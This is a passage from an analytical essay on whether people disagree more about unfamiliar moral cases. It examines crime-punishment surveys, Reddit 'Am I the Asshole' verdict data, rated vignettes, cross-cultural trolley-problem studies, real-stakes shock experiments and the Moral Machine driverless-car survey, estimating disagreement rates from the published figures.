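Robinson and Kurzban considered frequency when choosing types of offense. According to Robinson, the types in the 24 scenarios make up 94.9% of the offenses committed in the United States. But that figure comes from a government survey of crime victims, and such surveys miss drug use and prostitution, which usually have no victim to interview. Within each type, the researchers still picked the facts they expected people to agree about.

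### Familiar crimes that divide people

The contested crimes are mostly familiar. Nearly every adult has heard a great deal about drunk driving, drugs, prostitution and abortion, and many have known someone involved in one of them. People still agreed less about these crimes, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason. Robinson and Kurzban in effect compared two kinds of ordinary crime: those where moral considerations mostly support the same judgment, and those where the considerations conflict or people hold different values. The comparison shows that familiar cases can be very divisive, but it leaves open whether strangeness would divide people further.

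Bestiality offers only weak evidence that people disagree more about exotic cases. Of the contested crimes, it is probably the furthest from most people's experience, and people were most evenly split on whether to punish it at all. But it is a single case, and it differs from the others in more than unfamiliarity, including in whether the victim is human.

Ashes are stolen less often than clock radios, but that isn't why people disagree about the theft. Like the theft on Mars, stealing a gadget nobody had heard of would give people no new reason to disagree if everyone accepted that it was worth as much as the radio. Robinson and colleagues are comfortable extrapolating well beyond their own scenarios for much the same reason, since most objects have an agreed value. But they say that only further research can show how much people agree about each new set of facts.

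Familiarity may even increase disagreement. Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, suggests that judgments outside the core depend more on reasoning, life experience and personal values, which differ between people. Someone whose sister was killed by a drunk driver and someone who often drives home after three beers both know the subject well, but their experience leads them toward opposite judgments.

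Familiarity over evolutionary time might still explain the agreement on theft and violence, but it doesn't fit some of the disagreement about other crimes. Jones and colleagues think it likely, though not proven, that evolution predisposed people to share intuitions about problems their ancestors often faced. Theft and violence would be familiar even when the stolen item is a microwave oven, while cocaine and marijuana laws would be new. But sex and unwanted pregnancy are at least as old as theft, and date rape, prostitution and abortion are among the crimes that people disagree about most.

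## Everyday dilemmas and vignettes rated for familiarity

Most people rarely judge crimes, but they often judge each other's promises, manners and family quarrels. The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, from which Chen and colleagues took their dilemmas, contains many such judgments. Commenters can use four tags to say who is to blame and a fifth to ask for more information, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Other users can vote comments up or down.

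### How often readers split

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with about 11.3 million verdicts. For each post, they calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the poster, giving more weight to comments with more upvotes. This share averaged 31% across posts.

This average could describe two very different forums. If readers split 31 to 69 on every post, the disagreement rate would be 43%. If they unanimously blamed 31% of posters and unanimously cleared the rest, it would be zero. The answer depends on how much the share varies from post to post, which we can estimate from the margins of error that Yudkin and colleagues report. Take the most common type of dilemma, in which the poster did something that a friend, relative or colleague disapproved of:

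1. The average share of blame is 32.7%, with a margin of error of 0.19 points, across roughly 145,000 posts. A margin that size implies a standard deviation between posts of about 37 points.
2. If every post had the average share, the disagreement rate would be 2 × 0.327 × 0.673, or 44%.
3. Variation between posts lowers the average rate by twice the variance, which is 2 × 0.37², or 27 points. That leaves 17%.

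The same method works for the other types whose frequency and margin of error are both known.

| What the poster may have done wrong | Share of posts | Average blame | Estimated disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something that someone close disapproved of | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| Overreacted | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Did not do what someone close wanted | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 23% | 35% | 19% |
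| Had an objectionable private feeling | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Passed judgment on someone | 9% | 43% | 20% |

Topics that attract more blame don't necessarily divide readers more. Overreactions, for example, attract more blame than private feelings do but seem to divide readers slightly less. The three rarer types have the highest estimated disagreement, as one would expect if familiarity led to agreement. But each estimate could be off by two or three points, and the number of posts about something is a poor guide to how often people encounter it.

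All these disagreement rates are probably too low, because upvotes exaggerate consensus. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead, reasoning that votes pile up on the majority's side. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also counted comments. The 1,618 dilemmas it kept were spread almost uniformly from an even split to full consensus, which implies an average disagreement rate of about a third.

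Comments aren't fully independent either, since people can read earlier ones before writing their own. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 people to judge forum dilemmas, showed some of them how the forum had split, and then asked again. Among those who saw only the split, people in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. People may therefore disagree somewhat more than even the comments suggest.

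### Disagreement that better data would not remove

For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 posts from the same forum, with 626,714 judgments. They wanted to train language models to predict how the community would judge a story, so they needed to know how accurate any predictor could be. The median post had only eight judgments, so a five-to-three split could mean that the community was divided or that most of its few dissenters happened to comment on that post.

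To separate these possibilities, Lourie and colleagues imagined an oracle that knows exactly what share of the community would choose each tag, but not what any particular person would choose. Its remaining errors come from disagreement between people. Nobody knows the true shares, so they estimated the oracle's score in three steps:

1. They used all the posts together to estimate how the true shares vary from one post to another.
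2. They combined that pattern with each post's own judgments to get a range of plausible shares for the post. A post with a score of five to nil, for example, may still have some dissenters in the wider community.
3. They drew shares from this range thousands of times, scored the oracle each time, and averaged the results.

When they tried the method on simulated data resembling the forum's, where they knew the right answer, it was off by 0.1%.

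The score they used, cross-entropy, measures how surprising the judgments are on average. It is 0 if everyone chooses the same tag, 0.69 if people split evenly between two tags, and 1.61 if they split evenly among all five. The oracle scored 0.74. A single post would have about that score if 79% of people chose one tag, 13% chose another, and 8% were spread among the other three. Two people would then choose different tags 36% of the time. Someone who knew only how common each tag is on the forum would score about 1.13, so knowing exactly how the community divides on each story removes only about a third of the uncertainty.

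More judgments of the same stories wouldn't remove the rest, but information about the commenters, such as their age or religion, might, by helping to predict who would say what. The oracle also can't distinguish a settled dissenter from someone who would answer differently tomorrow. In Chen and colleagues' control group, which saw nobody else's verdicts, people changed their verdict or lost confidence only 5.3% of the time when asked again. That is too little to explain an even split, although people asked twice within minutes may just repeat their first answer.

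Familiar stories can divide readers almost in half. One poster in the collection had kept quiet about a friend cheating on his wife, and seven readers blamed the poster while eight did not. A much odder story, about someone who answered a stranger's crude request for sex by sending him to a Holocaust museum, split readers less evenly, with 38 blaming only the stranger, 17 blaming the poster and five blaming everyone. In a third case, all 14 readers who gave a verdict approved of having a stranger's car towed, because the poster had already told him not to park there.

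Lourie and colleagues also paired everyday acts at random and asked five people which act in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, all five said that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Across 10,000 such pairs, the oracle's score was about 0.50, which means two people would disagree 32% to 36% of the time.

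In the model, Ana and Ben disagree because they put different weights on the same two considerations. If most disagreement arises that way, a person's answers to some dilemmas should help predict their answers to others. In a follow-up, Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 people about the same 20 pairs of acts and looked for a few underlying traits that would account for their answers. Using these traits explained the answers little better than treating each answer as unrelated to the rest. This is only weak evidence against the model, because acts paired at random often have nothing to do with each other, and when neither is clearly worse, people may be close to guessing.

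### People post when they are unsure

Yudkin and colleagues define everyday dilemmas as difficult situations in which the right action is uncertain, and they note that the forum may miss acts that are extreme or clearly wrong. It probably also misses most acts that are clearly fine, so the rate of disagreement on the forum can be far higher than in ordinary life.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 everyday acts are clear, with a disagreement rate of 2%, and the other 50 are divisive, with a rate of 45%. The average rate over all the acts is about 4%. If people post one in a hundred of the clear acts and one in five of the divisive ones to a forum, it receives about ten of each, and the average rate there is 24%, about six times the rate for all the acts.

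Researchers can add further selection when they choose which dilemmas to use. Chen and colleagues chose 105 of their 135 dilemmas from posts on which the minority made up at least 30% of verdicts. This suited an experiment on how people respond to controversy, but it means their sample can't show how common controversy is.

The way people tell their stories may have the opposite effect. Readers hear only the poster's account, which probably leaves out the other party's best points. If both sides told their stories, readers might disagree about some cases that now seem easy.

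To check whether the forum's users are unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the United States census, to describe an experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. How often each of the 29 types of dilemma came up in this sample correlated at 0.73 with how often it came up on the forum. A separate group's judgments of how wrong the acts were correlated at 0.68 with how often the forum blamed the poster. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Reddit, but the selection effect remains because the question itself asked for cases of doubt.

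The forum therefore mostly contains cases that are ordinary but involve conflict. Comparing them with Robinson and Kurzban's core crimes can't show how unfamiliarity affects disagreement, since both sets contain familiar kinds of cases.

### Vignettes with a familiarity score

A better test would use short stories that people have rated for familiarity. In 2010, Knutson and colleagues published norms for 150 such vignettes based on everyday experience, with 15 in each of ten categories such as lying, compassion and being unfaithful. In one, the narrator lends money to a friend, a struggling musician. Participants rated every vignette from 1 to 7 on 13 scales, including moral appropriateness, harm to others, how often such events happen, and how familiar they are to the participant and to people in general.

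Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, gave a Persian translation of a set of everyday moral stories to 25 people, mostly health workers, at two hospitals in Tehran. A panel of psychiatrists judged only four of the 150 stories incompatible with Iranian culture. The researchers used factor analysis to group rating scales that rise and fall together. They found the same three groups in Iran and the United States, which they called norm violation, intention and social affect.

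Two groups can be similar in this way and still disagree a great deal about morality. Suppose Americans approved of white lies and condemned hurtful truths, while Iranians did the reverse. Both groups would rate whatever they saw as a norm violation as morally inappropriate, so those two scales would be correlated in both countries, even though the groups disagreed about every story.

The researchers also left all three scales for frequency and familiarity out of the analyses because they didn't regard them as moral factors. None of the Tehran study's eight steps relates a vignette's familiarity to the spread of its ratings, so the study doesn't show whether people agree more about familiar stories.

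The calculation itself would be easy. For each vignette, one would take the average familiarity and the standard deviation of the moral ratings, then see whether the two are correlated. The result would be harder to interpret:

- **The ends of the scale limit the spread.** On a 7-point scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 3 when the average is 4, but only about 1.7 when the average is 6.5. If rare acts tend to be extreme and common acts mild, people could seem to agree more about the rare ones for this reason alone. The comparison should therefore use vignettes with similar averages.
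- **Small samples blur the spread.** With 25 raters, each vignette's standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%. A real link would look weaker than it is.
- **Familiar stories may contain more conflict.** People often lend money to friends, and they also often face awkward choices between a friend and a partner. A correlation alone can't separate these two features.

Ratings of personal familiarity allow a cleaner comparison, because the same story, with the same conflict if it has one, is familiar to some people and strange to others. Researchers could test whether people who have been through something similar agree with each other more than people who have not. The two groups might still differ in other ways. For example, people who have been unfaithful may share a reason to be lenient about infidelity.

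### Plausible, familiar and weird

Researchers who dislike trolley problems have written more realistic dilemmas. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes 13 of these, adapted from a set that Körner and Deutsch drew from historical events. The choices include whether to quit a job at a laboratory that tests on animals and whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. Unlike in trolley problems, the outcomes are uncertain.

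In the trolley problem, following the rule usually means doing nothing, but this varies in the realistic sets. In one of six further dilemmas in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, a surgeon must decide whether to give the only available heart to an older patient who is next on the waiting list or to a younger one who is more likely to survive. Here, following the rule means acting. In another, a soldier in the Second World War must decide whether to attack an enemy outpost, which will probably harm civilians but may shorten the war.

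People do command attacks and allocate hearts, but few readers have done either. A plausible case can therefore be as far from people's experience as an implausible one. If people disagree less about the surgeon case than about the trolley case, it might be because they find the surgeon case more believable rather than more familiar.

Weirdness is different again, and researchers have failed to separate it from the content of an act. Moral psychologists often compare harmful acts with "impure" ones, such as disgusting or sexually deviant acts that may hurt nobody. In 2015 Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that the commonly used impure scenarios were also weirder and less harmful than the scenarios about harm. If people judge the two sets differently, the cause could therefore be impurity, weirdness or the lesser harm.

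Their point was about how people judge purity, but it applies equally to disagreement. People split almost evenly over punishing bestiality, for example, but many find it disgusting as well as weird, so weirdness alone may not explain the split. A fairer test would keep the harm the same and change only how weird the act is. For instance, someone could ruin a stranger's hearing aid by stamping on it or by filling it with maple syrup. If people disagree no more about the syrup than about the stamping, weirdness by itself probably does little to divide them.

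### An experiment that would separate the factors

A study could extend the same idea to conflict by writing each story in four versions. In the familiar version without conflict, Maya promises to help a friend move house but stays at home to watch television. In the familiar version with conflict, she instead stays with her sister, whose husband has just left her. The two unfamiliar versions are the same, except that everyone lives on Mars and the friend is moving to another dome.

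Different accounts of moral disagreement predict different results:

| Account | Effect of unfamiliarity when there is no conflict | Effect of unfamiliarity when there is conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Only conflict divides people | None | None |
| People judge strange cases unreliably | More disagreement | More disagreement |
| Custom settles familiar conflicts | None | More disagreement |
| Personal experience divides people | None | Less disagreement |

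The first account is the model of Ana and Ben, with the conflict kept equally strong. The second is close to Machery's view of unusual cases. An example of the third is that nearly everyone accepts that an ambulance may run a red light, because society settled that conflict long ago. The fourth follows Robinson's suggestion that life experience increases disagreement on contested matters.

Maya's broken promise, like the theft on Mars, is a weak test of the second account because only the setting is strange. A stronger test would make the promise itself strange. Suppose her friend is about to be frozen for fifty years and she promises to visit his capsule every month. He will never know whether she came, so some readers may think she no longer owes him anything. The version "without conflict" would then contain a conflict. A separate group should therefore rate how familiar each version is,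 how much harm it involves and how strong the reasons are on each side, before anyone else gives a verdict.

The disagreement rate also has a ceiling of 50%, which could hide an effect. Suppose everyone feels the same pull toward one verdict, plus a personal leaning that varies normally between people. In the version without conflict, the shared pull is twice the standard deviation of the leanings, so about 98% of people give the same verdict. In the version with conflict it is half the standard deviation, and 69% do. Now suppose unfamiliarity makes the leanings vary by half as much again:

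| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 4% | 17% |
| Conflict | 43% | 47% |

Unfamiliarity has the same effect on people's leanings in both rows, but the disagreement rate rises by about 12 points in the first and only 4 in the second. Researchers should therefore avoid conflicts that already divide people almost evenly, and compare estimates of the underlying leanings as well as disagreement rates.

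They would also need many stories, since people might disagree about a single story because of something peculiar to it. For each story, they would need about 290 people per version to tell an 80–20 split from a 70–30 split with reasonable confidence. Asking some participants again a few weeks later, when they have forgotten their first answers, would distinguish sincere dissent from wavering.

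## Trolley variants across countries

Trolley problems already provide part of the experiment described above. Researchers have asked people in dozens of countries about versions that differ in how the five people can be saved but are otherwise the same. The results show how much disagreement can change without the case becoming any stranger.

### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used three versions of the trolley problem. In each, an empty boxcar is rolling out of control toward five people, and a man in blue can save them, but one other person will die.

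- **Switch.** The man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will hit one person.
- **Loop.** The side track curves back toward the five. If the man diverts the boxcar, it will hit one person on the side track and grind to a halt before it can loop around.
- **Footbridge.** The man is on a bridge over the track, next to a large person. If he pushes this person off, the boxcar will hit them and slow down. The man is too light to stop it himself.

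The cases differ in two main ways. First, the death is only a side effect in Switch, where the rescue would work even if the one person were absent, but it is a means of saving the five in Loop and Footbridge, where the rescue needs that person's body to stop the boxcar. Second, the man uses personal force against his victim only in Footbridge.

Loop therefore resembles Footbridge in the first respect and Switch in the second. It separates the two factors imperfectly, because many people find it hard to decide whether the man intends the death in Loop or merely foresees it.

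### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues collected the answers on the Moral Machine, a website better known for its dilemmas about driverless cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, about 70,000 visitors answered all three trolley questions, in random order and in one of ten languages. For each question, they saw pictures of the two possible outcomes and chose what the man in blue should do. Every country in the analysis had at least 200 respondents.

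In all 42 countries, people favored sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The country averages give these disagreement rates:

| Case | The one person's death | Personal force | Average share in favor of sacrifice | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | No | 81% | 31% |
| Loop | Arguably a means | No | 72% | 40% |
| Footbridge | Means | Yes | 51% | 50% |

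Kendall's W is 1 if each country counts as one judge ranking the three cases, yet two people asked about Footbridge disagree about half the time, which is nearly the most a yes-or-no question allows. Individuals could disagree this much even if they all ranked the cases in the same order. Suppose everyone who would push the large person would also be willing to divert the boxcar in the other two cases, and everyone who would divert it in Loop would also divert it in Switch. Then 51% of people favor all three sacrifices, 21% favor only Switch and Loop, 9% favor only Switch, and 19% favor none. Two people drawn at random would disagree about at least one case 65% of the time, purely because they differ in how many of the sacrifices they favor.

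Most of this disagreement is probably between people in the same country. Even if the share in favor of pushing had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across countries, two people from the same country would disagree about Footbridge 48% of the time on average.

The order of the cases by disagreement rate (the table's last column) is less secure than their order by support (the column before it). If support for each sacrifice were 20 points lower in some country, the shares in favor would be 61%, 52% and 31%. The cases would stay in the usual order by support, but the disagreement rates would be 48%, 50% and 43%, so Footbridge would now divide people least.

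The website's visitors were unusual. Of the about 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. In an older sample, a clear majority might reject pushing, which would mean less disagreement about it.

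### Equally strange, but not equally divisive

Hardly any of the 70,000 people can have encountered a runaway boxcar, so the three cases are about equally unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain why these people disagreed so much more about Footbridge than about Switch. If anything, the act in Footbridge is more familiar, since most people have pushed someone and few have operated a railway switch.

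The strength of the conflict is a better explanation. The previous section modeled each person's answer as a shared pull plus a personal leaning. To match the averages in the table, the shared pull toward sacrifice must be 0.88 standard deviations of the leanings in Switch, 0.58 in Loop and 0.03 in Footbridge. The leanings can vary by the same amount in all three. People split evenly over Footbridge because the reasons for and against pushing almost cancel out, so each person's leaning decides their answer.

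Some of the fall from 81% to 51% may also reflect doubts about the story. Bauman and colleagues' students questioned whether a man's body could stop a train, and someone who doubts this has a good reason not to push. The same doubt arises in Loop but not in Switch. Doubting the story is also different from finding it unfamiliar.

Strangeness might still add a similar amount of disagreement to all three cases. Testing this would require a familiar dilemma in which the reasons are as closely balanced, and the Reddit forum offers a rough substitute. Counts of its comments suggest an average disagreement rate of about a third, close to the rate for Switch and well below that for Footbridge. This gives no sign that strangeness adds much disagreement to Switch, but the comparison is weak because nobody has matched the two sets of dilemmas for difficulty. People post on the forum when they are unsure,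 while philosophers designed trolley problems to bring out a conflict.

### Which step depends on the country

Countries may agree about one difference between the cases and disagree about another. Awad and colleagues looked for this with funnel plots, which show the gap between two cases in each country against that country's sample size. If the true gap is the same everywhere, the gaps measured in small samples will vary widely by chance, and those measured in large samples will be close together. Chance could easily move the gap between Switch and Loop by three or four points in a sample of 200, but would rarely move it by more than one point in a sample of 10,000.

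The gap between Switch and Loop varied less among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, so people nearly everywhere seem to respond to the difference between those two cases in much the same way. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among countries with large samples, which is the opposite of what chance would produce. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

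They also found that people accept sacrifice more readily overall in countries with higher relational mobility, where it is easier to form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with support for sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The correlations held after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

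Their explanation is that where people can't easily replace their friends, it is riskier to express support for sacrificing one person to save several, and perhaps even to hold that view. Other experiments have found that people have less trust in someone who endorses such a sacrifice, and are less keen to have them as a partner.

If this is right, social pressure can influence verdicts on a case that a community has never discussed, as long as people already know that a willingness to kill makes a bad impression. That weakens the idea, raised earlier, that exotic cases divide people because there is no consensus to conform to. But the evidence for the explanation is indirect. Researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that the opposite result would have made sense, because people who compete for new partners have their own reasons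 to seem trustworthy. And the correlation came mostly from the Asian countries, and the reported significance levels suggest there were only six of them.

### Conflicting results on East and West

Smaller studies often compared China or Japan with the United States and found that people in the Asian country accepted sacrifice less. Awad and colleagues found the same difference. But these comparisons exaggerate the gap between East and West, because the United States was among the Western countries most in favor of sacrifice, and China and Japan were among the Eastern countries least in favor. Asian countries also differed greatly from one another.

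The smaller studies don't fully agree either. In one that Awad and colleagues review, Russians accepted sacrifice less than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons did. A larger study found no such difference between Russians and Americans, but it did find lower acceptance in China in all three cases. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found that Chinese participants were less willing than English ones to flip the switch, but did not find them less willing to push.

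Where such differences exist, they can be tiny compared with those between individuals. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, Americans gave intervention an average approval rating of 3.83 and the other cultural group gave it 3.71. The standard deviation within each group was about 1.5, more than ten times the difference between the two averages.

Studies also disagree about whether culture changes the gap between cases. Many Labs 2, a large replication of well-known psychology experiments, found no evidence that it changes the gap between Switch and Footbridge, and neither did two other comparisons. Many Labs 2 had much smaller samples than the data behind the funnel plots, which may explain why the two seem to disagree. In 17 of its 19 countries, people favored sacrifice more in Switch than in Loop, but the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The two exceptions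 had a median of 39 people per case. In samples that small, chance typically moves the gap by about ten points, which is as large as the gap itself. Since some countries' samples were too small to detect the gap reliably, Many Labs 2 could easily have missed differences in its size.

Bago and colleagues (2022) ran a further test in 45 countries. People in all 45 accepted sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case, according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*. Personal force made sacrifice less acceptable in each of the study's Eastern, Southern and Western clusters of countries. In the Western cluster, it had a larger effect when the harm was also intended as a means, but the evidence on this was inconclusive in the other two.

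Results from small-scale societies differ. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, had a weaker preference for sacrifice than Canadians. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Both groups presumably have less experience of railways than Canadians do, so inexperience alone doesn't consistently make people more or less willing to accept sacrifice. It also doesn't always divide a group evenly, since most people in the Nicaraguan group gave the same answer.

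Awad and colleagues suggest that the universal order of the three cases comes from basic cognitive processes, because cultural norms would be unlikely to produce the same order everywhere. Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this. Societies might also share the order because they have all found it useful to discourage people from attacking each other directly. Under either explanation, societies that share the order still disagree about the verdicts.

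### Approving of an act and being willing to do it

Answers to trolley problems depend on how researchers word the question. In one experiment that Jiang and Harvey review, 85% of participants said they would act, averaged over the switch and footbridge cases, but only 65% considered it permissible. Those averages correspond to disagreement rates of about 26% and 45%. In another experiment, 52.5% said they would act, even though 65.7% thought acting would be wrong. Two studies may therefore get different results because of their wording, even if their participants don't differ.

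Jiang and Harvey asked participants how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. In both countries, participants rated others' approval higher than their own likelihood of acting. The difference was larger among the Chinese participants, and Jiang and Harvey infer that what others would think influenced these participants more. That is possible if they would act only when nearly everyone approved, but someone who followed the opinion they attributed to others would show no difference.

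They also lowered the stakes in half of the cases, where the train would cause severe injuries with no lasting consequences instead of deaths. This made no detectable difference to how willing people were to act in either country. The model of Ana and Ben predicts this result if the change reduces the harm to the one person and the benefit to the five in the same proportion.

### Shocking one mouse to spare five

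None of these answers had real consequences. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) tested what people would do in a version of the switch case with live animals. Students in Belgium entered a laboratory with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks, but the students didn't know this.

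Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the five mice be shocked rather than press the button. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. Two randomly chosen students would therefore disagree about 27% of the time in the real version and 45% of the time in the hypothetical one.

Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people who have never been in such a situation may misjudge what they would do, and that people may differ in how vividly they can imagine a case from a written description. Unfamiliarity could then contribute to disagreement indirectly, since two people who would act alike in front of the cages could disagree about the written case because they have to imagine an experience they have never had. People may also answer hypothetical questions partly to make a good impression. The experiment can't separate these explanations,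 and some students may not have taken the threat seriously. On average, the students put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, although most also felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most skeptical didn't change the results.

The students had also rated the sacrifices in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those who approved more were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical mouse case, but Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link between approval and what students did in the real one. They concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior.

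Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalyzed the data and found that this conclusion was too strong. Greater approval of sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one. Only the first figure differs reliably from 1, but the two don't differ reliably from each other (their logarithms are 0.46 apart, with a standard error of about 0.5). The data therefore don't show that the ratings predict real choices any worse than hypothetical ones. Evans and Brandt also confirmed that students redirected the shock more often in the real version. In a reply, Bostyn (2019) cited this as one of three findings showing that people react differently to real dilemmas.

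### Real money on the tracks

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested the same link over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier and gave them a version with other participants' one-dollar bonuses in place of the potential victims. Pulling a lever saved the bonuses on the main track and destroyed those on the side track.

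People who had consistently minimized deaths in the old questions were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize losses throughout the new ones. That is a notable link after so many years, but some of the choices were easy because only one track had bonuses. When Dickinson looked only at cases with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to seven points and was only marginally significant.

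About 87% of participants destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in all of these two-sided cases, so in any single case two people would disagree at most 23% of the time, which is less than in Switch. Losing a dollar is much more familiar than facing a runaway boxcar, but it is also much less serious, and a bonus someone was only promised may not seem fully theirs. People may have agreed more because they objected less to taking it.

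### Shocking one person to spare two

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest real counterpart to a trolley problem so far. The experiment put 794 participants in a room with three of the experimenters' assistants. Two of the assistants would receive a real electric shock, painful but safe, unless the participant chose to have the third one shocked instead. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that to intervene, participants had to go over to the third assistant, make eye contact and push a button attached to that assistant's shoulder.

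The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. According to the research paper, those answers predicted their choices moderately well, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay. Participants' distance from the people who might be shocked didn't significantly affect their choices. That doesn't contradict the finding on personal force, since nobody had to push anyone.

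After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched. According to Bostyn, a participant's first choice did not predict the second. The switching rate is consistent with this, since 32% would switch if 80% of people redirected the shock each time and the two choices were unrelated.

Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, and by the second round some of the assistants had already been shocked. For these participants the second choice was a different moral case, even though the numbers were the same. In a survey, their switch might look like wavering.

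Participants also mentioned considerations that are absent from a standard trolley problem. One thought that the two people sitting together could bear the shock more easily because they had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be alone. Another felt that fate had decided who sat where and did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. People who agree about whether it is right to harm one person to spare two could still disagree about either of these reasons.

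## The Moral Machine: driverless cars and forced choices

The 42-country trolley survey was a side project of the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016 to find out what people want driverless cars to do when a crash is unavoidable. About 2.3 million people had used it by the end of 2017. Their answers are probably the largest collection of judgments on any exotic moral case. But other researchers soon got very different answers by letting people say that a car should treat everyone equally.

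### Thirteen crashes at a time

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the study's website saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, killing one group and sparing another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

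Each group had one to five members, chosen from 20 characters that included a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. Awad and colleagues studied nine attributes. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car would have to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one entirely random.

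The design allows about 26 million dilemmas, so the website collected only about one and a half answers per dilemma on average, and hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice. The data therefore can't directly show how often two people disagree about the same dilemma, or how often one person changes their answer to it.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues instead calculated an average marginal component effect for each attribute. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the measure to compare language models with people, describes it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes and the others stay constant. For age, the calculation has three steps:

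1. Take the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one.
2. Find how often people spared each group, averaging over all the other attributes.
3. Subtract the older group's share from the younger group's.

The software varied the circumstances at random, so the young were no more likely than the old to be jaywalking or standing in the car's path. A difference between the shares therefore reflects age.

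The difference of 0.49 is the gap between how often people spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one, not the share of people who want to save the young. People had to spare one group or the other, so the two rates add up to 100%, and a gap of 49 points means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the effects for all nine attributes, which convert in the same way:

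| Preference | Average effect | Share of choices that fit it | Highest possible disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | 33% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% | 37% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% | 38% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% | 44% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% | 44% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% | 49% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% | 49% |
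| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | 50% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 50% |

The last column assumes that every dilemma of a given kind split people in the same proportion. If some dilemmas were easier than others, the average disagreement rate was lower than the column shows.

Awad and colleagues regard the first three preferences as strong enough to be building blocks for machine ethics. In a manuscript version of the paper, they consider the last two too weak to matter much for policy.

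### What the averages hide

Very different populations could produce the figure of 74.5%. If about a quarter of people always spared the old and everyone else always spared the young, two people chosen at random would disagree 38% of the time. Alternatively, everyone might spare the young except when the young are jaywalking and the old are not. If that happened in a quarter of the dilemmas, the figure would be about the same, but nobody would disagree.

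Small effects are even more ambiguous. The effect of 0.12 for gender could mean that few people take gender into account, but it would also be 0.12 if 56% of people always spared women and 44% always spared men.

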